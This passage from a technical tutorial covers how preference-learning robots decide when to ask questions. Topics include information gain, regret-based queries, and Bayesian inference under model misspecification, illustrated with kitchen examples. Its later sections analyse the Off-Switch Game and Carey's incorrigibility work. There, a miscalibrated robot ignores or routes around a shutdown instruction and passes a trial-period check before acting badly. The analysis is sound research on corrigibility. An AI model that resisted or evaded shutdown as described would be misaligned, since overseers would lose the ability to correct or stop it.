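Twenty-two people tried all three versions. The value-of-information version asked 8.24 questions on average, the uncertainty version 10.33 and the random one 8.81. The value-of-information version never repeated the question it had just asked, while the uncertainty version did so 8.51 times on average, presumably because the answers left its uncertainty above the threshold. Among people who cared more about speed than lane, the car's average speed differed from the preferred speed by 7.9% with the value-of-information version and 14.7% with the uncertainty version. Participants agreed more strongly that the value-of-information version asked at the important decision points (5.32 against 4.00 on a seven-point scale), but their other ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions.

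The formula printed in the paper needs correcting before the method is implemented, because it puts the maximum over actions inside the average over hypotheses. This lets the robot take the best action for each hypothesis, as if it already knew which one was true. The mug robot would then score 1 both before and after the answer, and every question would be worth zero. The maximum belongs outside the average, as in the formula above, because the robot has to pick one action for all the hypotheses it still holds.

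In principle, the threshold should equal the utility lost by asking a question, but Myers and colleagues chose the value that produced the number of questions they wanted. Their calculation also assumes that the robot will ask nothing further, so it undervalues questions that are useful only in combination. For example, the child's first "no" leaves the dishwasher ahead of the shelf, but a second, independent "no" from someone equally unreliable would put the shelf ahead.

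### Choosing a question by information gain

A robot that is learning someone's preferences for later use often can't compute a value of information, because it doesn't yet know which decisions the answers will serve. Designers then usually have it maximise the information gain, which they can write in two equivalent ways:

IG(Q) = H(θ) − Σ P(q) H(θ | q) = H(q) − E[H(q | θ)]

θ is the hypothesis about what the person wants. The first version defines the quantity as the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. In the second version, H(q) is the robot's uncertainty about which answer it will hear, and the term after the minus sign is the person's own uncertainty when they answer, averaged over the hypotheses.

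The second version is much easier to compute for reward weights. It needs only the probability of each answer under each sampled set of weights, so the robot avoids the errors of estimating a posterior's entropy from samples.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about the person's own uncertainty. Its method, DemPref, learns reward weights from demonstrations and then from choices between two movements, as the APReL library can. Earlier systems picked the pairs by volume removal. After an answer, the probabilities in the robot's belief add up to less than 1 until the robot rescales them, and volume removal picks the question expected to reduce that total the most. For a choice between two movements, this means maximising 1 − Σ P(q)², which is highest when the robot expects each answer q with probability 0.5.

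Unfortunately, a question that compares a movement with itself meets that condition perfectly, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question scores higher. The answer halves the probability of every hypothesis, but rescaling restores it, so the robot learns nothing. Questions about nearly identical movements have the same fault. In their example, a car has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed only to between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph would be better splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

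Information gain removes the fault by subtracting the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's. In all these cases the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit. If the person would choose at random, their uncertainty is also 1 bit and the gain is zero. If each preference they might hold clearly favors one option, their uncertainty is zero and the gain is 1 bit. If people pick the option that suits them three times in four, their uncertainty is 0.81 bits and the gain is 0.19 bits.

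This protection depends on the rationality coefficient β in the model of the person. A robot that assumes a very high β predicts that people will notice tiny differences, so it has little uncertainty to subtract and may go back to asking about 24.9 and 25.1.

DemPref also has a stopping rule. The designer gives each question a cost c(Q), and the robot picks the question with the largest IG(Q) − c(Q), stopping when that value is negative. Bıyık and colleagues present this rule as optimal, but their proof only covers questions chosen in advance. It relies on the fact that earlier answers can only reduce, on average, the information a given later question adds. When a first answer determines which follow-up is worth asking, a pair of questions can justify its cost even though neither question would alone, and the rule then stops too early.

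The designer's harder problem is expressing the cost in bits. There is no natural way to convert a wrong delivery or a minute of somebody's time into bits, and a bit about an unimportant preference counts as much as a bit about a dangerous one. Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule only on simulated users. Their cost favoured questions in which the two movements differed mainly in one feature, and they set its level using 100 simulated users whose true preferences they knew. With 100 others, the robot stopped close to the point where gain minus cost was highest.

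Real people took part in two other studies. In the first, 15 participants taught a Fetch robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. They thought DemPref's robot did the task better and preferred DemPref for future use (p < 0.05 for both), but did not find it easier (p = 0.297). Some complained that each question took about 45 seconds to generate. This version of DemPref still used volume removal, so its success is evidence for combining demonstrations with questions, not for information gain.

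The second study compared the two ways of choosing questions. Fifteen people answered questions about a driving simulator and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people answered questions about the Fetch arm. Each saw 15 questions from each method, in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). The two movements in those questions looked indistinguishable less often in driving and tossing, but the difference was not significant with the Fetch arm. In driving and tossing, people preferred the movement the robot produced after learning from information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

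Starting from a demonstration also reduced the number of questions needed. With one simulated demonstration and 10 questions, DemPref learned as much as a version without demonstrations did from 30 questions in driving and 20 on the Fetch arm. But on the simulated arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, three demonstrations gave worse results than one because poor demonstrations concentrated the belief in the wrong place.

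### Questions that would not change the behaviour

Information gain measures how much a question reduces uncertainty about the reward, whether or not that uncertainty affects what the robot does. Suppose the weight on keeping a wet mug away from the laptop is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the robot should take the long way round whenever the weight is above 1. If the owner can answer clearly, asking whether the weight is above or below 5 has the highest information gain, a full bit. But the robot would take the long way after either answer, and it would still be wrong one time in ten, as before. Asking whether the weight is above or below 1 yields only 0.47 bits but removes every error.

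Wilde, Kulić and Smith raised this objection in *Active Preference Learning Using Maximum Regret* (2020). *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes their method as a search for two sets of weights that are both plausible and would lead to a serious mistake if the robot confused them. The method multiplies the probabilities of the two sets by the regret, which is the reward lost when the robot follows the best movement for one set but the person holds the other, counted in both directions. It then shows the person the best movement for each set. In the example, the owner would see the long way and the short way and pick one.

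When the goal is to find the best movement, this approach works better than information gain. However, the robot has to find the best movement for every set of weights it considers. This takes little computation for a choice between two routes, but a robot arm has to solve a new planning problem for each set of weights.

Ellis and colleagues avoid the planning by letting the designer define what it means for two reward functions to agree. The robot then chooses the question with the highest score

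S(Q) = Σ P(q) E[f(θ, θ′) | q]

where θ and θ′ are two reward functions drawn independently from the belief after answer q, and f measures how well they agree. For the laptop, f could be 1 if both lead to the same route and 0 otherwise. Two draws agree with probability 0.82 before any question. The question about 5 raises this only to 0.84, and the question about 1 raises it to 1. If f is instead the logarithm of the posterior density, the score reduces to information gain.

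Of the three versions of f tested, one checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to comparisons, and another checks whether they rank movements similarly. The third uses EPIC, an established distance between reward functions that treats them as the same when they always lead to the same best policy. In one experiment, a robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. It asked its questions with one model of arm, but the reward was meant for another. All three versions beat information gain on all three measures of agreement. Only two versions could be applied to an artificial 15-feature task and to comments from two Reddit forums, and both beat information gain there too. The largest improvement was 85%.

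These experiments favour the new method because the robot always learned in one setting and used the reward in another. Ellis and colleagues could measure agreement on examples from the second setting, which plain information gain cannot use. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain in a single setting. All the answers came from simulated people, and about 95% of the answers were consistent with the true reward. In the Reddit task, the version that compares predicted answers was better at ranking than the version that compares rankings, so choosing f to match the goal doesn't guarantee the best result.

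The method needs no new samples for each possible answer, because the robot can reweight the ones it has. But it averages over pairs of samples, so with 1,000 samples a full average has a million terms for each candidate question, whereas information gain needs 1,000 answer probabilities per option. A designer can compute f once for all the pairs and reuse it, or average over a random subset of them. Ellis and colleagues give no running times.

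When the robot has only a few possible actions, a simpler fix is to sort its samples by the action they lead to, as it did for the mug's destination, and maximise the information gain about the action instead of the weights. In the laptop example, the robot then asks the question about 1 first.

### Goals nobody listed and features nobody taught

All these methods assume that the robot starts with a set of hypotheses and a sensible first belief. In Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a cooking robot has no list of recipes. A language model proposes possible goals from what the person has said and done, scores them, and revises the list as the cooking goes on. The robot, whose method is called BALI, asks a question when

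H(g) > C(t) log n

where H(g) is the entropy over the current goals, n is their number and C(t) is the cost of interrupting. The cost jumps after each question and then declines steadily to a minimum, which keeps the robot from asking twice in quick succession.

The highest entropy that n goals can have is log n, so the rule in effect compares C(t) with the entropy as a fraction of its maximum, and a given C(t) means the same thing as the list of goals grows. But the rule is still an entropy threshold. Ghose and colleagues describe their robot as asking when the expected information gain outweighs the cost, whereas the rule compares the cost with all of the entropy, including the part that no available question would remove.

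The robot first decides whether to ask, then looks for the question with the largest expected fall in entropy. For simplicity, it treats all answers to a question as equally likely, which makes it overestimate the value of asking about unlikely possibilities. For the mug, it would expect a question about the desk to reduce entropy by 0.84 bits instead of 0.47, because it would assume a 50% chance of a "yes" when the true chance is 10%.

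The questions still helped. In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot identified the right recipe at 57.5% of the steps and made 4.90 mistakes per session when it could not ask questions. When it could ask, it was right at 75.2% of the steps with a small language model and 78.9% with a larger one, and mistakes fell to 4.10 and 3.12 per session, respectively. It asked about two questions per session, in recipes that averaged 23 steps. There is little evidence from real kitchens. Three people from the research group tried the robot, which needed 12 to 14 seconds of processing at each step.

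A different problem arises when the robot has the right list of features but the person taught some of them badly. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup away from the laptop and forget to keep it away from people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, point out that a belief built from such demonstrations can be confidently wrong about the neglected feature. A robot that chooses questions by information gain then asks about other features, or uses its first questions to correct the error.

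Their remedy is to raise the uncertainty on purpose. A variance-based test on the demonstrations identifies the neglected features, and a language model picks out those that are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, flattens its belief about the neglected ones, and holds the irrelevant ones near zero. When it then chooses questions by ordinary information gain, it asks about the neglected features. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about before they compare the two movements.

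In simulation, the corrected belief improved the reward of the robot's chosen movements by 13.0% over standard information gain after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement in any configuration was 30.8%, after four questions. Twelve people then answered questions with and without the corrected belief, and with and without an explanation. Each change raised the reward significantly, and together they raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects. People found questions with an explanation easier to answer, but they did not rank any of the four versions significantly above the others.

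The participants' robot always knew which features had been neglected, but a robot in use would have to work that out. In the simulations, the robot sometimes marked a well-taught feature as neglected and discarded good information. When only one feature was neglected, explanations helped the simulated robot at first, but its performance then declined because answers about a single feature don't indicate how to balance it against the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot learns, but leave the timing to future work.

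### Leaving the decision to someone who can say no

Instead of asking about preferences, the robot can announce what it is about to do and let the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses this choice with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot believes that its plan has a utility of +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If it defers to a person who always approves a good plan and refuses a bad one, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The value of information from the person's answer is therefore 6 − 2 = 4, and deferring is the best option as long as asking reduces utility by less than 4.

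People make mistakes, though. If the person misjudges both good and bad plans with probability e, deferring yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

With a 10% error rate, the result is 5, so deferring is still better than acting alone. Once the error rate passes 40%, the result falls below 2 and the robot would do better to act alone. The kind of mistake also matters. If the person never blocks a good plan but approves some bad ones, the result can't fall below 2, because approving every plan has the same effect as letting the robot act alone. If the person blocks every bad plan but also some good ones, deferring becomes worse than acting alone once they block more than two thirds of the good plans.

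With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that thinks its plan is probably good gains from deferring only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's own probability of being wrong. That limit is 40% for a robot that is 60% confident in its plan and 5% for one that is 95% confident. Many competent people would exceed 5% on an unfamiliar task.

The robot computes all of this from its own belief. If it gives a bad plan a 99% chance of being good, it calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.9 for deferring to a perfect judge. It will act alone if deferring carries a penalty above 0.1, even though the person's refusal would have prevented a loss of 10.

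## Detecting that every hypothesis is wrong

The robot that gave a bad plan a 99% chance of being good had an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Entropy does not measure whether the robot's list of hypotheses includes the true one. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. When one hypothesis loses probability, the others gain it, even if they all fit the evidence badly.

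*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the statistical literature, calls a model misspecified when none of its parameter values describes how the data arose. By that definition almost every model is misspecified, so a designer needs to know when the error is large enough to matter and whether the robot can detect it.

### The mug that belongs in the bin

In the cracked mug example, the owner wants the mug in the bin next to the dishwasher. The robot considers only the dishwasher, the shelf and the desk, and gives each a probability of 1/3. The owner can nudge the arm in four directions, one for each of these places and one for the bin. The robot's model gives a nudge towards the bin a probability of 0.02 if the mug belongs in the dishwasher and 0.01 if it belongs on the shelf or the desk. Each nudge towards the bin therefore doubles the probability of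 the dishwasher relative to that of the shelf or the desk.

| Nudges towards the bin | Probability of dishwasher | Entropy (bits) | Chance of these nudges if the dishwasher is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.58 | – |
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 1 in 50 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.92 | 1 in 125,000 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.38 | 1 in 310 million |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 1 in 10¹⁷ |

With an asking threshold of 1 bit, the robot stops asking after the third nudge and heads for the dishwasher. The owner nudges harder and more often, which makes the robot more certain. Ten nudges that were aimed at the dishwasher, each with a likelihood of 0.6, would have left an entropy of 0.01 bits. The posterior is almost the same in both cases, although the first series of nudges is about 10¹⁵ times less probable under the leading hypothesis. The size of the likelihoods would distinguish the two cases, but the robot discards it when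 it rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

### Where the belief settles

Statisticians can say which wrong hypothesis will win. They measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(g ‖ p) = Σ g(a) log₂ [g(a) / p(a)]

where g(a) is how often the person really takes action a, p(a) is how often the hypothesis predicts it, and the sum runs over all the actions. The divergence is zero only when the two agree everywhere. If the owner always nudges towards the bin, the divergence is log₂(1/0.02), or 5.64 bits, for the dishwasher and 6.64 bits for the shelf and the desk. The difference of 1 bit per nudge is the doubling of the odds in the table.

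Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, even if that hypothesis is false. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the smallest divergence is finite, the prior puts enough probability near the closest hypothesis, and the hypothesis space is not too complex.

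A list of three places meets the last two conditions as long as each place has some prior probability. Independence is more doubtful, because an owner's next nudge depends on how the arm reacted to the last one. The Boltzmann model meets the requirement of a finite divergence because it never assigns a probability of zero. This lets it tolerate people's slips, but it also removes an alarm. If every hypothesis gave a nudge towards the bin a probability of exactly zero, the update would divide zero by zero and the software would flag an error.

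When every hypothesis is wrong, more evidence only moves the belief closer to the best of the wrong answers. Jewson notes more generally that a larger sample reduces the influence of a bad prior but usually not that of a bad model. The spread of the posterior is also unreliable. When the model is wrong, a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability may contain the closest parameter value in fewer than 95% of repeated samples.

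When two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, a Bayesian robot can become nearly certain of either one by chance. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show this with a fair coin and a model that allows only a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. In the kitchen, an owner might choose between the cupboard and the hook at random, with equal probability, while the robot considers only owners who choose the cupboard 80% or 20% of the time. Each mug in the cupboard multiplies the odds that the owner strongly prefers the cupboard by 4, and each mug on the hook divides them by 4. After 100 mugs, with 55 in the cupboard, those odds are about a million to one. More than a third of such runs are at least that uneven in one direction or the other.

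### Inferring how well the person's behaviour fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, make use of the likelihoods that the ordinary update throws away. Their robot infers the rationality coefficient β of the Boltzmann model along with the person's objective θ, instead of fixing β in advance. It keeps a joint belief and updates it after each input u from the person:

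b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) b(θ, β)

If an objective explains the person's input, the person looks nearly rational under it and β is high. When none of the objectives explains the input, the person looks erratic and β is low under all of them. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. They set the length of the weight vector to 1, which fixes the scale of the rewards and makes values of β comparable. They suggest that a robot working with a person should stop and ask when the most probable β is below a threshold for every objective.

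Joint inference also changes the entropy. At β = 0 all objectives predict the same random behaviour, so the input leaves the robot's belief about the objective at its prior. Suppose the mug robot allows β to be either 0 or its usual value. An owner who nudged at random would choose the bin's direction with probability 0.25, which is 12.5 times the probability under the dishwasher hypothesis. After ten nudges the robot is almost certain that β is 0, and each of the three places is back to a probability of 1/3. The entropy is then 1.58 bits, so a robot with an entropy threshold would ask.

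In the first experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's hypotheses combined three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table, and its distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues used 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They approximated the denominator of the Boltzmann model with 1,500 sample movements.

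When people had to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right objective a high β. With all 12 combined, the robot still found the right objective, but the most probable β fell from about 100 to about 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop. When people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the belief spread almost evenly over all the objectives at the lowest values of β, as a designer would want.

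Two further set-ups were harder. In the first, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position, and some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop too. From one of those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. In the second, the robot had the right feature, closeness to the table, but most people did not demonstrate it as the model predicted. They lowered the cup gradually, whereas the mathematically best path drops to the table at once and stays there. A single demonstration was therefore inconclusive, although all 12 together gave a clear result.

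### Learning less from pushes that make no sense

The joint belief takes too long to compute when a person pushes the robot in the middle of a task. For such corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the effort. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then compares it with the actual push:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient push, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes it straight down, so u is close to u* and β̂ is large. Someone trying to straighten a tilted cup may also lower it a little, but they push much harder than lowering it required, so β̂ is small.

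The robot converts β̂ into a probability that one of its features explains the push. It then multiplies its usual change to the weights by a factor based on that probability, so a push that it cannot explain leaves the weights almost unchanged. To calibrate the conversion, Bobu and colleagues told 12 more people which feature to correct and recorded single corrections from them. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would learn things people had not meant to teach it.

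Another 12 people corrected the robot while it was learning. The robot carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and its model included that feature in some cases but not others. Each person used both the new method and a standard one that treats every push as reliable. When the model lacked the feature, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001) and its weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025), but neither measure differed significantly when the model included the feature.

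Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they reported no significant difference in whether the robot understood what they wanted or completed the task as they wanted. The method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from a push it cannot explain, but a robot that cannot represent the angle of a cup will still tilt it. The study tested whether the robot should disregard such a push and did not test whether it should ask about it.

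Bobu and colleagues regard one limitation as fundamental. When the hypothesis space is rich, some wrong hypothesis will usually explain an input fairly well, and the robot will treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise. Only many varied inputs can expose the error, because no single wrong hypothesis is likely to fit them all. Their method also cannot distinguish a missing objective from a bad model of how people act. A low β may mean that the owner wants the bin, or that they want the dishwasher but are struggling with the arm. Bobu and colleagues tested the method only on a simple movement task with a few features.

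### What other repairs do with the same ten nudges

Designers have several alternatives to inferring β. The table applies them to the mug after ten nudges towards the bin.

| Change to the robot | Leading belief | Entropy (bits) | Does a 1-bit threshold trigger a question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dishwasher, 99.8% | 0.02 | No |
| Treats each nudge as random with probability 0.1 | Dishwasher, 84% | 0.80 | No |
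| Raises each likelihood to the power 0.1 | Dishwasher, 50% | 1.50 | Yes |
| Infers β jointly (0 or the usual value) | Three places, 33% each | 1.58 | Yes |
| Adds "none of these" with a prior of 1% | None of these, almost 100% | Almost 0 | No |
| Adds the floor beside the bin with a prior of 1% | Floor, almost 100% | Almost 0 | No |
| Adds the bin with a prior of 1% | Bin, almost 100% | Almost 0 | No, and it need not |

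The last three robots have the same entropy. One knows that it does not know, one is wrong, and one is right.

A predictive check compares what the person did with what the robot's hypotheses led it to expect, without changing the robot's belief. A low likelihood alone proves little, because if the owner had 50 equally sensible ways to nudge the arm, each would have a likelihood of 0.02. Suppose an owner who wanted the dishwasher would nudge towards it 60% of the time, towards the shelf 28%, towards the desk 10% and towards the bin 2%. The surprise of a nudge is log₂(1/p), where p is its probability. This hypothesis predicts an average surprise of 1.4 bits, while each nudge towards the bin has a surprise of 5.6 bits.

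If the robot raised the alarm at the first such nudge, it would raise a false alarm in 18% of ten-nudge episodes in which the dishwasher was right. Waiting for a second such nudge within ten nudges reduces this to 1.6%. The robot would then stop after two nudges towards the bin, before its entropy fell below 1 bit.

The check misses errors that don't make the predictions less accurate. For example, an owner who keeps pushing the arm aside to reach the sink makes the same movements that the dishwasher hypothesis predicts. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a more troubling case, in which a robot follows a person's orders for a trial period and gains its independence only if its model has predicted those orders accurately. Suppose the robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It correctly predicts that the person will choose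 this action every time, passes the check, and from then on performs the bad one.

A robot can include a "none of these" hypothesis in its belief to detect that all its other hypotheses are wrong. In the mug example, this hypothesis predicts all four directions equally and starts with a probability of 1%. Its probability rises to 16% after one nudge towards the bin, 76% after two and 98% after three. By then the entropy is only 0.16 bits, too low to prompt a question, so the robot needs a separate rule to stop and ask when this hypothesis is the most probable. Joint inference of β doesn't need this rule because the same evidence increases the robot's uncertainty about the places.

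The designer also has to decide what "none of these" predicts. If it spreads its probability evenly over 40 things that someone could do to the arm, most of which no owner does, each nudge direction gets only 0.025. After ten nudges, "none of these" would have a probability of 22%, and the dishwasher would still be the most probable hypothesis. The correction method of Bobu and colleagues includes a similar hypothesis, under which a push is noise around the robot's current path. They had to tune the width of that noise by hand, and found that the robot treats every push as meaningful if the width is far too small or far too large.

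Treating every nudge as possibly random guards against slips, as the survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback describes, but it only delays the error. With this safeguard, the robot in the table's second row needs 30 nudges instead of ten to reach 99.8%. It judges each nudge separately, so it treats ten odd nudges in a row as ten separate accidents and never counts them together as evidence that its list of hypotheses is incomplete.

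A longer list helps only if it contains the right place or nothing that resembles it. The floor beside the bin explains the nudges well, so the robot would put the cracked mug there, and neither a predictive check nor "none of these" would reveal the mistake. Longer lists can also slow learning. Grünwald and van Ommen studied regression models that could use up to 50 or up to 100 input variables, although only four mattered. The models assumed that the noise has the same size everywhere, but half the data points had no noise. For the first 100 observations or so, the average squared error of the 50-variable version was about three times that of the best model available, and the model's estimate of its own error was too low. With 100 variables, the error took longer to fall. When the noise assumption was true, the extra variables did no harm.

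Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data are like this. But a robot that uses one β for every situation makes a comparable assumption. That assumption fails when the owner steers the arm precisely in open space but clumsily near the sink.

### Making the belief less sure of itself

Raising the likelihoods to a power η below 1 gives a tempered posterior, which changes less with each observation. At η = 0.1, ten nudges count as one. The mug robot then asks for help, but it would also ask if the ten nudges really were aimed at the dishwasher, because they would still count as one and leave an entropy of 1.30 bits. If the owner keeps nudging towards the bin, the tempered robot assigns the dishwasher a probability of 99.8% after 100 nudges. Jewson adds that a single power generally cannot correct the uncertainty of all the parameters at once.

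Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it forms the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, calculates how badly a hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior would predict the next observation, and adds up these losses. It then keeps the η with the smallest total. In their experiments, SafeBayes predicted far better than standard Bayes when the noise assumption was false and nearly as well or better when it was true. Choosing η by a standard Bayesian method failed. Joint inference of β may also fail, because most of their models could already learn the amount of noise and still became overconfident.

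Grünwald and van Ommen interpret SafeBayes as a predictive check for a belief that does not settle. If the model were right, the hypotheses that share the posterior should soon make nearly the same predictions, and they proved that a Bayesian expects this under idealised conditions. With the fair coin, the belief looks settled at most moments, but over a long run it keeps switching between the two hypotheses. Adding up the disagreement at every switch reveals that the model is wrong. A robot could use the same idea by counting how often it becomes almost certain and then changes its mind.

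In the bin example, however, the belief moves steadily towards the dishwasher, and the total disagreement stays below 0.4 bits however long the owner keeps nudging. SafeBayes would choose η = 1, which gives the ordinary posterior, because the dishwasher is the best predictor on the list. Predictive checks based on surprise detect this case after two nudges but can miss the whimsical owner, since each choice of the cupboard or the hook is fairly probable under both hypotheses. A designer therefore needs both checks to detect both faults.

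Jewson also reviews methods that replace the logarithm of the likelihood with another measure of fit. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so one very improbable observation can outweigh all the rest. A bounded measure limits how much an accidental bump of the arm can change the robot's belief. It does not help with the bin, because the robot can still only settle on one of the listed places.

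### Whether to blame the model or the rule

A Bayesian can reply that the updating rule worked correctly. The robot calculated which of three places was most likely, given that the mug belonged in one of them, and 99.8% for the dishwasher is correct under that assumption. The designer supplied the assumption, and it was false. If the designer adds the bin as a fourth place, with a prior of 1% and a likelihood of 0.6 for a nudge towards it, the bin's probability reaches 99.8% after three nudges.

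This is sound advice for a robot still in development, because testers can collect the things people ask for and extend the list before the robot goes on sale. It helps much less once the robot is in somebody's kitchen, because the robot must first find out that none of its hypotheses is right. The posterior cannot show this, so the robot needs a check from outside the posterior, such as a test of surprise or an objection from its owner. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of the difficulties, but warns that flexible models can be harder to interpret and take more computing time, and that even very complex ones may be misspecified.

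Once a check suggests that every hypothesis is wrong, an open question works better than a list of options. If the object belongs in the bin, "Dishwasher, shelf or desk?" has no correct answer, and an owner who picks the nearest option makes the robot's belief worse. "Where should this go?" lets the owner name the bin. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues goes further by extending its hypothesis space during use. But a robot that invents a hypothesis to explain the last few nudges should not also count those nudges as confirmation. Bobu and colleagues warn that rebuilding the hypothesis space from each new input risks fitting it to the most recent observations.

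A second defence of Bayes' rule does not require any of the hypotheses to be true. Jewson presents the posterior as the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, with fit measured by the logarithm of the likelihood. This justifies using the posterior to weight the hypotheses, but not reading 99.8% as the chance that the mug goes in the dishwasher. A robot that uses entropy to decide when to ask for help depends on that reading.

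### A robot that sees no reason to stop

In the Off-Switch Game, the robot deferred because it could learn about the value of its plan from a person's refusal. Carey examined how an error in the robot's model affects this incentive. His setting is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is.

In his example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a fact that only the person knows. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers the risky action either way. These faulty robots lose 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

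Adding an instruction to shut down changes nothing, because shutting down is worth 0 to the faulty robot and carrying on is worth at least 2. Even when the robot is completely undecided between its two hypotheses, with an entropy of 1 bit, it calculates that the person's answer has no value, because the same action is best under both. An entropy threshold below 1 bit would make the robot ask, but it would then ignore the reply.

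Carey writes that a trivial modification would produce the same failure from a wrong prior, though he does not work that version out. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites him for the claim that a robot with a wrong prior over the person's values or rationality can resist correction, which goes beyond the games he analysed. Suppose, for example, that a robot is about to empty a mug into the sink and considers only water and cold tea as possible contents. It has given medication a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. When the owner says "stop", the robot concludes that the owner has made a mistake, because emptying the mug would be right in both cases it considers.

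Defenders of the framework can answer that the robot will defer when the assumptions are true. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL robot will respect requests to shut down under four conditions, including that the robot knows everything the person has observed and that the person never requests a shutdown without need. Designers of a household robot can rarely assume either. Carey's objection is also more basic, since people want an off switch for when the designers' assumptions have failed.

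As an alternative, he tested a robot whose code makes it obey the shutdown instruction regardless of its beliefs. The person can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This yields 1 from each of the nine sound robots in ten and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the instruction is unavailable, it takes that route. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot switch itself off. Giving it a reward exactly equal to what it expected to gain by continuing works only if the robot loses something by avoiding the switch.

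Carey concludes that the shutdown command should run through a small, separate module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even when the prior and the reward function are wrong. He leaves open how to build a robot with no incentive to disable or avoid that module. For the robot at the sink, a stop button that cuts power to the arm would save the medication without changing the robot's belief about what is in the mug.

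## Separating missing knowledge from noise and acceptable variety

The robot that took the cracked mug to the dishwasher did not ask for help because its entropy was too low. High entropy can also mislead a designer, as with the owner who chooses between the cupboard and the hook on a whim. Suppose a delivery robot meets a box in the middle of a corridor, with room on both sides. The people who demonstrated the task passed such boxes on the left about half the time, so the robot predicts 50% left and 50% right, an entropy of 1 bit. It should pick a side and drive on, because nobody minds which one it takes.

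Now suppose there is wet paint on the floor on one side of the box, and the robot doesn't know which. It again gives left and right 50% each, but a wrong guess would spoil the floor, and a passer-by could tell it in one word which side is wet. The entropy is 1 bit in both corridors, so a robot that asks whenever entropy exceeds a threshold will ask in both or in neither.

### Two ways to reach one bit

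Predictive entropy can't separate these cases because the robot computes it after averaging its hypotheses into a single prediction, which hides any disagreement between them. To recover the disagreement, let y be the outcome, here left or right, and let each hypothesis or model θ give it a probability p(y | θ). The average prediction is p(y) = Σ p(θ) p(y | θ). The mutual information between y and θ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the individual predictions from this average:

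I(y; θ) = Σ p(θ) Σ p(y | θ) log₂ [p(y | θ) / p(y)]

The logarithm of the ratio equals log₂ p(y | θ) − log₂ p(y). Summing the part with log₂ p(y | θ) gives −E[H(y | θ)], where E[H(y | θ)] is the entropy of each model's own prediction, averaged over the models. In the part with log₂ p(y), averaging p(y | θ) over the models gives p(y), so the sum is the predictive entropy H(y). Rearranging gives

H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

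Predictive entropy is therefore the expected conditional entropy plus the mutual information. The table applies this to two equally credible models.

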